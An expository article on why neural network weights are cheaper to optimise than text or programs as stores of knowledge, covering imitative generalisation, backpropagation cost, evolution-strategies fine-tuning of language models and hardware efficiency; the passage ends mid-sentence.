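# Why neural network weights are cheap to optimise as a representation of knowledge

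## What does it mean to hold knowledge in weights, and what is the alternative?

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and it must store what it learns in some form. Today that form is usually a set of weights, also called parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in an artificial neural network. The network uses a long series of simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a dog breed, and the weights determine what the arithmetic does. Large networks have billions of weights. A training procedure sets them by running the network on examples, measuring the error, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many thousands of times.

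Sentences and computer programs can hold knowledge too. People can read them, dispute them and reject them before anyone relies on them, which is hard to do with a billion numbers. Builders of capable systems still choose weights almost every time, largely because searching through settings of weights takes far less computation than searching through sentences. How far that advantage extends matters to imitative generalisation, a proposal for systems that would learn hypotheses people can read and judge. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

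### One task in three forms

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) studies a prediction task called the Number Game. A player sees a few whole numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, then judges which other numbers belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that the remaining powers of two belong, think 24 is possible, and think 23 is very unlikely.

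A player who settles on the powers of two has adopted a hypothesis, a possible explanation of the data. The hypothesis can be written in English as "powers of two", or as a line or two of code that halves a number until it is odd and returns true if the result is 1. Ellis's system uses both forms. A language model proposes concepts in English and translates each into Python code, which the computer runs on every number from 1 to 100.

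Weights can hold the same hypothesis. A number written as seven binary digits is a power of two if exactly one digit is 1. One artificial neuron adds up the digits, and another computes the excess, which is the amount by which that total exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. The output is the total minus twice the excess. This gives 1 when one digit is 1, 0 when two are, and a negative number when more are, so an output above one half means the number is a power of two. The network consists of eighteen numbers: fourteen weights on the digits, all equal to 1; two offsets, 0 and −1; and two output weights, 1 and −2.

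The phrase, the program and the network agree on every number from 1 to 100, but they belong to different hypothesis classes. A hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses that a learning method can choose from. The network's class is every possible setting of eighteen numbers, the phrase's is every string of English, and the program's is every Python program. Learning is a search through the class, and it requires a loss, a number that measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data.

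Suppose that partway through training the last output weight is −1.5, when it should be −2. The number 24 has two 1s in binary, so the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when it should be 0. If the loss is the squared error, it is 0.25. Differentiating the loss with respect to this weight gives a slope of 1, so lowering the weight by 0.1 should reduce the loss by about 0.1. The actual reduction is 0.09, to 0.16. The gradient lists the slopes for all eighteen weights, so it gives a direction in which to change them all at once to reduce the loss.

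The phrase "powers of two" can't be adjusted gradually. Changing a word can give "powers of three" or "multiples of two", but each change jumps to a different set of numbers, with nothing in between. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026), which searches over hypotheses written in English, describes the space of texts as discrete, variable in length and without any useful gradient. These problems also apply to program text.

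Fit alone does not settle which hypothesis to believe. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives the data. Ellis's model treats the examples as random draws from the members of the concept, with a small allowance for error that can be ignored here. Seven powers of two lie between 1 and 100, so each example has a probability of 1/7 under that hypothesis, against 1/50 under "even numbers". One example favours the powers of two by a factor of about 7, and four examples favour them by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600. Yet the hypothesis "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" gives each example a probability of 1/4, so its likelihood is more than nine times that of the powers of two.

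Hardly anyone would take that list seriously because people also weigh the prior, which is how plausible each hypothesis is before the data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to give the posterior, which is how plausible the hypothesis is afterwards. Ellis took the prior from a language model and then tuned it to the judgements of eight human players. This brought the system's predictions very close to human judgements that the tuning had not used. When the system wrote its hypotheses in Python instead of English, its predictions matched human judgements much less closely, even with tuning. So the form in which a learner writes its hypotheses affects which ones it favours.

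Networks have a prior as well. Many settings of the weights fit any given data equally well, and the architecture, the starting point and the training method between them determine which setting comes out. This preference is the implicit prior; nobody wrote it down. (The link with likelihood is close, since in most training the loss is just the negative logarithm of the likelihood.)

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, give some direct evidence that the form in which knowledge is held affects more than how easy it is to optimise. They worked on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. They trained two neural models with the same architecture on the same problems, one to write a program that explains the examples and the other to predict the answer directly. The models solved different puzzles. Writing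 programs worked better for exact computation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier perceptual patterns.

Knowledge stored as text also needs a model to interpret it. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) treats a language model and its written prompt as a single function whose parameters are the words of the prompt. The words can change while the model's billions of weights stay fixed, but the model still needs those weights to interpret the words. Comparing text with weights therefore means comparing where newly learned knowledge is stored, because a system that stores it as text almost always has weights too.

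### How imitative generalisation works

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts from a dataset D of questions with known answers and a second set D* of new questions that may differ in kind. D might hold forecasting questions from the past few years, and D* questions about the years ahead. The ordinary approach fits a network to D and runs it on D*. How the network generalises to D* depends on its implicit prior, and Christiano thinks the resulting model is nowhere near what a sensible person would believe after absorbing the same data. He regards this as a safety problem as well as a source of error.

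If D is small, we can hire someone to study all of it and answer the new questions. If D* is too large for that person to finish, they can answer a random sample, and a network can learn from those answers to answer the rest as they would. But D may contain perhaps billions of examples, too many for anyone to study. In that case, Christiano gives the person a readable hypothesis about the data, z, which might be a few pages of background material containing forecasting models, assumptions and estimates of various quantities. The person takes z as given and reasons from it, without needing to have seen D.

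The best z is the one that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

Prior(z) is how plausible people find z on its face. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person would give to the answer y after seeing the question x and accepting z. The expression is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains. If the examples are independent, the posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood for each example, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. This form is convenient because a person only ever judges z by itself or one example at a time, and the machine adds up the results over D.

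Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, set out the procedure in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021):

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are, and how plausible a given answer is if a given z is true. Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask anyone for such probabilities outright, so people compare pairs instead. Two networks learn to imitate the two kinds of judgement.
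2. A search procedure uses these imitators to look for the z with the highest total.
3. As the search moves to new candidates, people judge some of those too, and the imitators train on the fresh judgements, so that they never have to extrapolate far.
4. People take the winning z and use it to answer a sample of the questions in D*. A final network learns to imitate those answers and then handles the rest of D*.

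Several steps in this list use ordinary networks, and one of Christiano's readers asked what would stop those networks from absorbing the facts in D themselves, making z unnecessary. Christiano replied that the imitators train only on what a person would answer given z, never on the true answers in D, so a fact about the data can improve the total only if it is in z. The final network works on questions from the same pool as its training sample, so it doesn't have to generalise from D to D*, which people have already done using z.

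That protection does not cover rare failures. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that a network trained on N human answers and then used on ten times as many questions could give a catastrophic answer about once in 10N questions, and that nobody would be likely to notice the problem during training. Christiano agreed that the procedure bounds only average quality and that rare failures need some other remedy.

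It is also somewhat unclear what kind of thing z is. Christiano wants it to express a full state of uncertainty, for example that a disease's reproduction number is between 2 and 3, and Barnes has likewise said that z is not meant to be a single best guess. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that every concrete version of the scheme seems to amount to finding the single highest-scoring z.

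### The husky on the snow

Barnes illustrates the procedure with dog breeds. The human labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. Every photograph of a husky in D happens to show snow, but some of the huskies in D* stand on grass. The rules "a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "many white pixels in the lower half of the picture" fit D equally well, so a network fitted directly to D could learn either, and it may well fail on the huskies on grass.

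Under imitative generalisation, z is the missing guidebook. Suppose one candidate entry for the husky describes the dog and another describes the snow. Labellers give the same answers on D whichever entry they follow, so the likelihood terms are equal and the prior decides between the entries. If the labellers find the snow entry a thousand times less plausible, its log prior is about 6.9 lower (using natural logarithms), and the search selects the description of the dog. A labeller with that guidebook answers "husky" when shown a husky on grass, and the final network learns from that answer.

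The likelihood can easily outweigh the prior, because the prior enters the total once and the likelihood enters once for every example. Suppose labellers put 99% on the correct label when given the snow entry, but only 90% when given the description of the dog, because huskies look like malamutes and the difference is hard to put into words. Each photograph then improves the snow entry's total by about 0.095 relative to the description's, and after 73 photographs the snow entry is ahead despite the prior. A sensible hypothesis therefore has to predict nearly as well as the shortcut. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes describes an extreme case in which z is an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. It would fit D very well, but everyone would be back to trusting the network. To prevent that, people would have to give the instruction a very low prior, and the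 search would have to be able to find something better.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a real classifier that was deliberately given the same fault, with the animals reversed. This simple classifier was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the prediction, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment is small, but it supports the assumption that people can recognise a bad rule when they see it. The students saw the rule only after training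 had fixed it, though, whereas Barnes's labellers would judge during the search.

Snow does not necessarily explain every such error. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examines a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into easy and hard sets by the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The benchmark uses the hard set to test sensitivity to unusual backgrounds. Confusion between similar classes can also lower accuracy on that set, so a drop does not by itself establish that a model relies on the background.

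### What the readable hypothesis has to match

The rival approach is the unrestricted neural baseline, an ordinary network trained directly on D, with no requirement that anyone can read what it learned. A method is competitive if it is nearly as capable as that baseline and needs nearly as few resources. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats these as separate criteria. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system does the jobs that people want advanced AI for.

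Christiano requires finding z to be nearly as easy as fitting a network to D, and he gives several reasons to doubt that it will be. Good hypotheses may be harder to find than good weights. Learning to predict answers given any z may be harder than learning to predict them directly, and searching for z while learning to predict from it may cause further problems. He also wants predictions on new cases of the same kind as D to be at least as good as those of a directly fitted network, so beating an unaided human forecaster is not enough.

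Barnes turns this into three requirements for z: it should be able to capture everything a network could learn, be easy to optimise, and be understandable to people. Weights meet the first by definition and the second well enough to have become the default, but they fail the third. A patient reader can work out that the weights in the eighteen-number network count binary digits, but only because someone arranged them to be legible, and training rarely produces weights this tidy.

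Text has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. People can read it, at least in modest amounts, but it has no gradient, and Barnes worries most about whether words can express certain kinds of knowledge reasonably efficiently. She imagines a blind person labelling photographs using only written instructions. The instructions would have to take them through the picture pixel by pixel, using arithmetic to find the edges, before they could identify a dog. Diagrams might help with vision, but it is much less clear what would help with protein folding.

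A program can in principle capture whatever a network can, because a network is itself a program. But a program that matched a large network by reproducing its arithmetic would be no easier to read than the weights.

These demands conflict so strongly that Christiano moved away from his first picture of z, an enormous body of text that another network would store in compressed form. In a later reply to a comment on his post, he reasoned that the weights are already a condensed version of D and that z only needs to compete with them, so it should be about the same size. He wrote that a competitive z "has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Barnes had already suggested one such z, a network with written annotations on its parts. If the search for a readable hypothesis ends there, the problem becomes how to make weights readable.

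Barnes calls imitative generalisation more a research proposal than an algorithm, and she said on AXRP that she and Christiano had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work. A commenter on Caleb Biddulph's 2026 post about a related method, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, still knew of no empirical work on imitative generalisation.

### Four meanings of "cheap"

The claim that weights are cheap runs together four costs, and they do not always move in the same direction.

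The computing needed for one update, meaning one improvement to a hypothesis, depends on how the hypothesis is represented. Updating weights takes one forward pass through the network on a batch of examples and one backward pass to obtain the gradient. In one of Zhang and colleagues' methods, a language model revises an English hypothesis by applying the current wording to a batch, proposing a new wording, and applying that too. Imitative generalisation also requires human judgement, or a network that imitates it.

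The number of updates is how many such improvements it takes to reach a good hypothesis, and text can need fewer of them than weights. Between 50 and 100 proposals were enough for Ellis's system in the Number Game, because a language model that has seen the examples makes good guesses, while a network usually needs thousands of small steps. But if a search has to be repeated until it succeeds, the updates in the failed attempts count too. When Zhang and colleagues ran Xiao's method fifteen times on the same simple task of fitting a straight line, the average squared error on test data ranged from 1.08 to 48.30.

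Storage is the space the finished hypothesis takes up. The thirteen-character phrase "powers of two" takes less storage than eighteen weights. But weights are the more compact way to store everything a vision model knows about images, since Barnes expects the equivalent text to be extremely long.

Once learning is over, a trained network needs one forward pass for each new prediction. With a text, someone or something has to reread the relevant parts and reason from them each time. A labeller using the guidebook has to do this for every photograph. The final network in Barnes's procedure makes this unnecessary because its weights hold the labellers' conclusions.

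## Why is a gradient so cheap, and what happens without one?

A gradient has one slope for every weight. Backpropagation computes all of these slopes with about two forward passes' worth of work, on top of the forward pass that produces the loss. Computing the gradient therefore takes only about three times as much work as computing the loss, even for a network with a billion weights.

### Backpropagation on three operations

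Take an artificial neuron with one input x, one weight w and an offset b, which also counts as a weight. Suppose that its output should be 0, so that the squared error is (wx + b)². With x = 2, w = 3 and b = −1, the loss takes three operations:

1. Multiply the weight by the input: p = wx = 6.
2. Add the offset: q = p + b = 5.
3. Square the result: L = q² = 25.

Backpropagation works through these operations in reverse, computing how fast the loss changes with each intermediate result. The slope of q² is 2q, so the loss changes 10 times as fast as q. A change in p or b changes q by the same amount, so the slopes for p and b are also 10. The input is 2, so a change in w changes p by twice as much, and the slope for w is 10 × 2 = 20. As a check, raising w from 3 to 3.01 raises the loss from 25 to 25.2004, close to the expected rise of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

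The slope at q was calculated once and used for both weights. In a deep network, a slope near the output is used for all the weights in the layers before it, and most of the saving in computation comes from this reuse. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, illustrates this with the product of a long list of numbers. Multiplying 1,000 numbers together takes 999 multiplications. The slope for any one of them is the product of the other 999, so calculating each slope separately takes nearly a million multiplications. A backward sweep finds all the slopes with two multiplications for each one in the original calculation, or about 2,000.

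The sweep has to run backwards to be efficient. The chain rule also works from the inputs towards the output, but then every intermediate result needs a separate slope for each weight. For a function of d inputs, this forward version takes d times as much computation, as Kakade and Lee (2018) note in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*. The backward version needs only one slope per intermediate result, because there is only one loss. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for functions with many outputs.

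### The cheap gradient principle

The general result is the cheap gradient principle. If a program computes a single number in T elementary operations, backpropagation can compute that number and its whole gradient in at most C × T operations. The constant C depends on which elementary operations the program may use, but not on how many inputs it has. By the Baur–Strassen theorem, C is 5 for programs that only add and multiply, and Kakade and Lee say the same factor often holds for other functions. A constant of 3 also appears in the literature, but that count ignores additions and any multiplication by a constant.

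First derivatives take exceptionally little computation. Evaluating the loss once gives one number, while backpropagation takes a few times as much computation and gives N numbers, one for each weight. The full table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change, has N² entries, and Gasnikov and colleagues estimate that it takes about N times as much computation as the loss.

The principle applies only if the whole calculation is a program made of operations whose derivatives are quick to compute. If the loss comes from a physical measurement or from someone else's simulation software, there is no record of operations to go back through. Imitative generalisation has the same problem, because a person's verdict on a hypothesis z is not the output of a program. Barnes's procedure uses networks that imitate human judgement, and gradients can be passed back through these, but this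 helps only if z consists of continuous numbers.

The theorem also assumes smooth operations, and most networks contain some that are not smooth. One neuron in the power-of-two network returned the excess above 1, or 0 if there was no excess. This operation, the ReLU, is very common and has a corner at 0. Kakade and Lee point out that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, yet TensorFlow and PyTorch both gave 0 as the slope at x = 0. Their own procedure gives a correct generalised slope with at most six times the computation needed for the function itself, under some restrictions on how programmers write the basic operations. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the principle to non-smooth programs using a looser notion of slope, again with an overhead that does not grow with the number of inputs. According to Gasnikov and colleagues,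 automatic differentiation produces this looser kind of slope, which is enough to prove that ordinary training converges. Corners therefore do little harm in practice, but an operation such as rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its slopes give no useful information.

The main drawback of computing a gradient this way is the memory it needs. In the example, the slope for w required the input x = 2, and the slope at q required the value q = 5, so the computer had to keep both numbers from the forward pass. In general it may have to keep a number for every operation, which makes memory the bottleneck in training large networks. The usual remedy is checkpointing, which stores some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward sweep. Recomputing all of them once takes one more forward pass.

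Programmers can also compute gradients more slowly than necessary. Graduate Descent's blog post *Evaluating ∇f(x) is as fast as f(x)* describes a line of published research in which the gradient of a statistical model took longer to compute than the model's output, and the gap grew with the size of the problem. The blogger and his co-authors got a simpler and faster algorithm just by applying backpropagation to the program that computed the output.

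### The bill for a billion weights

In a language model, the forward and backward passes together take about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone, which is below the theoretical limit of 5. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through N weights takes about 2N FLOPs, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. The backward pass does two multiplications per weight. Multiplying the incoming slope by the stored input gives the slope for the weight, as in 10 × 2 above. Multiplying the incoming slope by the weight gives a slope to pass to the previous layer, which in the example would be 10 × 3. With the additions, the backward pass takes about 4N FLOPs, which brings the total to 6N. This estimate leaves out operations that involve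 no weights, such as comparisons between tokens, which become significant in long texts.

A network with a billion weights therefore needs about 6 billion FLOPs per token to compute the loss and the gradient together. Without backpropagation, the obvious method is to nudge each weight in turn and measure how the loss changes. That takes one forward pass for the starting point and one for each weight, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per token. Backpropagation could compute about 333 million gradients with the same number of FLOPs. The gradient from nudging would also be less accurate, because rounding errors swamp the effect of a very small nudge and the curvature of the loss distorts the effect of a larger one.

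### Searching in random directions

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient without backpropagation and without nudging the weights one at a time. They change all the weights at once, at random, and then move the network towards the changes that scored well. One update has three steps:

1. Draw n random perturbations, ε₁ to εₙ. Each is a list of N independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The number n is the population.
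2. Run the network once for each perturbation, with its weights θ changed to θ + σεᵢ, and record the score Rᵢ. The small number σ sets the size of the changes.
3. Estimate the gradient of the score as ĝ = (1/nσ) Σ Rᵢεᵢ, and move the weights a short way along it.

Most versions first subtract the average score, so the weights move away from perturbations that score below average. Over many draws, the estimate averages out to the exact gradient of a smoothed score, which is the mean score of randomly perturbed networks around θ. The original score can therefore be all-or-nothing, with no slope.

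A single draw is almost useless, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they align. The squares of a direction's cosines with N perpendicular axes add to 1, and a random direction is equally likely to point any way, so its squared cosine with the gradient averages 1/N. With a billion weights, the typical cosine is about 1/31,600, which puts the angle within two thousandths of a degree of a right angle.

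Averaging over a population of n perturbations improves the alignment slowly. As long as n is much smaller than the number of weights, N, the typical cosine between the estimate and the gradient is at most about √(n/N). In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) derive an expected squared error of (N + 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient, for a score that is close to linear over the range of the perturbations. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient itself therefore requires a population about as large as N, and nudging each weight in turn would then take no more computation.

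Theory suggests that no general method can avoid the extra evaluations needed without a gradient. Gasnikov and colleagues review results for smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and much simpler than a neural network's loss. For such functions of N variables, the best methods that use only function values need about N times as many evaluations as the best methods that use gradients. Over a wide range of accuracies, no method that uses only function values can avoid that factor. These are worst-case results, however, and a particular network may be far from the worst case.

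### Fine-tuning with thirty perturbations

In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, a method for fine-tuning, which is the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. MeZO uses only forward passes, with a single random direction for each update, and needs no more memory than running the model. Worst-case theory implied that training would be about a billion times slower for a model with a billion weights, yet the method worked, which was the first sign that language models might be an easier case.

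Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, then fine-tuned all the weights of models with half a billion to eight billion weights, using a population of only 30. Earlier researchers had used populations in the thousands on networks with a few million weights at most. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The researchers compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation to train a model to produce answers that earn a high reward. Evolution strategies reached higher accuracy on all seven models. On one with three billion weights, they raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, against 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run. The researchers used the same evolution strategies settings for every model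 but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four sets of problems, and GRPO won seven of the eight contests. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
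|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The teams' results differ far more for GRPO than for evolution strategies. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain this. The large advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported for evolution strategies is probably due partly to a weak GRPO baseline. Even so, evolution strategies, which never compute a gradient, came within about four percentage points of GRPO in every comparison but one, much closer than the worst-case theory would suggest.

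GRPO and evolution strategies also used similar amounts of computation. GRPO has one model write a group of answers to each question and then makes the better answers more likely, while evolution strategies have each perturbed model write one answer. Abdi and colleagues gave both methods 30 answers per question, and on every task except Countdown both reached their best accuracy after a similar number of updates. Both methods use 2N FLOPs to write each token, and GRPO then uses roughly another 6N to learn from it, so by this count an update with evolution strategies takes less computation.

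This setting favours evolution strategies, though. The reward depends on whether a finished answer is right, and backpropagation can't pass through that check. GRPO has to estimate its gradient from a sample of answers, so its direction is noisy too. If the correct text is available and the loss measures how well the model predicts it, backpropagation gives the exact gradient for that text at 6N FLOPs per token, whereas thirty forward passes take 60N and give a far worse direction.

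Random search can still be the better choice when memory is limited. Evolution strategies don't store intermediate results for a backward sweep, and a computer can regenerate each perturbation from its random seed instead of storing it. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors (GPUs), which raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. The gradient-based method GRPO was not feasible in that setting because its optimiser needed extra memory.

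Models trained with evolution strategies may also be better in some respects. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion weights and counted a problem as solved if any of k answers was correct. On school mathematics problems, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at k = 2 and did better for larger k. Hayes works in the same laboratory as Qiu, so confirmation from another laboratory would be useful.

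### Why so few perturbations can be enough

Thirty perturbations cannot give an accurate gradient for seven billion weights. The estimate has a cosine of about 1/15,000 with the true gradient, so for each unit of useful movement the network moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026), also from Qiu's laboratory, examines how a model can still improve. In its experiment, a model of this size was fine-tuned on 800 small Sudoku puzzles. For much of the run, all thirty perturbed models scored worse than the unperturbed one, yet the unperturbed model kept improving, so the method was not working by finding better models and copying them.

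Their explanation treats the score as a surface with a slope and some downward curvature. In simplified form, the expected improvement from one update is

αG − α²C / 2n,

where α is the step size. G depends on the slope of the score and on how clearly the scores separate good perturbations from bad ones. C is the downward curvature of the score, added up over all N directions. The population n appears only in the second term, which is the penalty for moving in irrelevant directions. Once n is large enough to make this penalty small, further perturbations add almost nothing, and on the Sudoku task the improvement levelled off at a population of about 30.

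C depends on how many directions affect the score. If the score is flat in nearly all directions, billions of them contribute nothing to C, and the network can drift a long way along them without harm. This is what it means for fine-tuning to have a low effective dimension. A low effective dimension doesn't align the estimate any better with the gradient, but it makes the misalignment much less harmful.

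Several results suggest that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combinations of the weights can work as well as adjusting all the weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. It also cites Liang and colleagues' finding that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in reward. Gasnikov and colleagues more cautiously call effective dimension a hypothesis about why MeZO works.

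*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct random search is ineffective and unstable in large language models, partly because its overlap with the gradient is tiny. It proposes searching a much smaller space, built from directions already known to reduce the loss. The Sudoku runs are fairly strong evidence against "ineffective", since the model improved for hundreds of updates despite a tiny overlap.

The perturbations also have to be the right size. When Dailey and colleagues tried smaller ones, some of the perturbed models beat the original, but training made less progress because random variation in the scores hid the real differences between directions. Larger perturbations lower every score but make those differences easier to detect.

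The population size needed also depends on the kind of score. Malladi and colleagues needed only one pair of opposite perturbations because they used a score that changes a little with every perturbation, such as the probability of the correct text. With a right-or-wrong reward, two perturbed models often get the same total, so comparing them gives no information. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies another problem with small populations. Qiu and colleagues rescale the scores in each population to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a population of two, this turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a trivial improvement counts as much as a large one.

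### Forgetting

Directions that make no difference to Sudoku may still affect what else the model can do. After training a model on Countdown, Abdi and colleagues tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense. Its accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, but under evolution strategies it fell by about 10% from its peak and was still falling after Countdown performance stopped improving at around 200 updates. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

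Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain this distance as the result of a random walk. With N weights, n perturbations and a step size of α, the squared distance from the starting point after T updates should be about α²NT/n. They trained a model with four billion weights, using 30 perturbations and a step size of 0.00075. For 100 updates the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.28. After three more tasks of 100 updates each, it gives 173, and they measured 173.00. The formula doesn't include the reward, so the weights would have travelled about as far if the scores had been random. GRPO moved the weights 1.00 from the starting point after the first task and 1.84 after all four.

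The damage in this experiment was moderate. With evolution strategies, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Stopping at 100 updates per task avoided the sharp losses on earlier tasks, although 300 updates gave higher accuracy on the task being trained. The random-walk formula implies that a larger population would also reduce the drift, but that halving it would take four times as many forward passes.

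### Pretraining with a million perturbations

Pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text, is a harder test because the network starts with random weights. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to pretrain a small recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a summary forward. It had six layers, each 256 units wide, and all its weights were 8-bit integers. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on new text, where lower is better, against 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width that learned by backpropagation. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.)

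We can't attribute the whole difference to evolution strategies, because the two networks also had different architectures, and the transformer used 32-bit numbers and a plain form of gradient descent, when most transformers learn with a more elaborate optimiser. Both scores are poor by current standards, since large language models get below 1 bit per byte on ordinary text.

The winning run used around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer and reached a loss about 5% lower. Both methods used the same amount of text per update, so the result shows that extra computing can extract more from limited data. How well the transformer would have done with 180 times the computing is unknown, since that could have trained a much larger network. The winning run would have needed even more computing without EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced for this work. EGGROLL builds each perturbation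 from two thin matrices, which lets a GPU test a large population at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Kaya and Hashemi have since halved the squared error of the estimate with the same amount of computing, by comparing each perturbation with the average of the others instead of with its mirror image.

A population of 2, comparable to MeZO's single pair, did much worse than the larger populations, even though it saw the same text. This is probably because far more directions matter at the start of pretraining. A network with random weights still has everything to learn, so moving in the wrong directions does more harm, and only a larger population can reduce that harm. Sarkar and colleagues did not measure the effective dimension, so this explanation is an inference. Their network probably had a few million weights, so their largest population would have had one perturbation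 for every few weights. A population of 30 on a seven-billion-weight model has one for every 230 million. The pretraining run could therefore follow the gradient fairly closely, but it needed many forward passes to do so.

A small population can sometimes be enough even when the starting weights are random. Dailey and colleagues used only 16 perturbations per update to train a network with 60,000 weights from scratch to recognise handwritten digits. The number of directions that matter probably depends on both the starting point and how much there is to learn, and a language model has much more to learn than a digit classifier.

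### Averaging and selecting

Evolution strategies do not use a gradient, but they still depend on weights being numbers. A weighted average of thirty perturbations of a network is itself a usable change to the weights. Averaging largely cancels the random parts of the perturbations, while the useful parts add up.

Dailey and colleagues tested how much the averaging contributes by following only the best of the thirty perturbations at each update, shortened to the length of a normal step. The model still improved, but more slowly than with the average. A search over sentences cannot average its candidates. It has to choose among whole ones, so it depends much more on having good candidates.

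## Why do weights suit parallel hardware?

An AI chip can perform the same number of operations hundreds of times faster when they are arranged one way rather than another. It is fastest at matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training and running a neural network.

### One multiplication for many tokens

In a layer that turns a list of d numbers into another list of d numbers, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The layer therefore has d² weights, arranged in a square table called a matrix. Applying the layer to one token means multiplying the token's list by this matrix. For B tokens, the computer stacks their lists as the rows of a second matrix and multiplies the two matrices. No row of the product depends on any other, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on the product at once.

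When the computer handles all B tokens together, the backward pass's two multiplications per weight also become two more matrix products. All 6N FLOPs per token in the earlier estimate are therefore matrix multiplication. The comparisons between tokens, which that estimate left out, are matrix multiplication too. *ForgeTrain* (2026) puts these comparisons at 15% to 27% of the operations in three small language models with up to a billion weights.

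A transformer also gets many rows from a single text. It learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Because the whole text is available during training, the network can make every prediction in one pass, as long as it hides the later tokens from each position. A text of 4,096 tokens then supplies about 4,096 predictions at once. A recurrent network has to process the positions in order, because its summary of the text so far depends on the previous step. A transformer also has to work in order when it generates text, since each new token depends on the one it has just produced.

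### Operations per byte

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it from memory. The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. For a d-by-d matrix of two-byte numbers applied to B tokens, the count is as follows:

- Each token needs d² multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 2Bd² operations in all.
- The chip reads 2d² bytes of weights and 2Bd bytes of inputs, and writes 2Bd bytes of outputs.

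Dividing the first by the second gives

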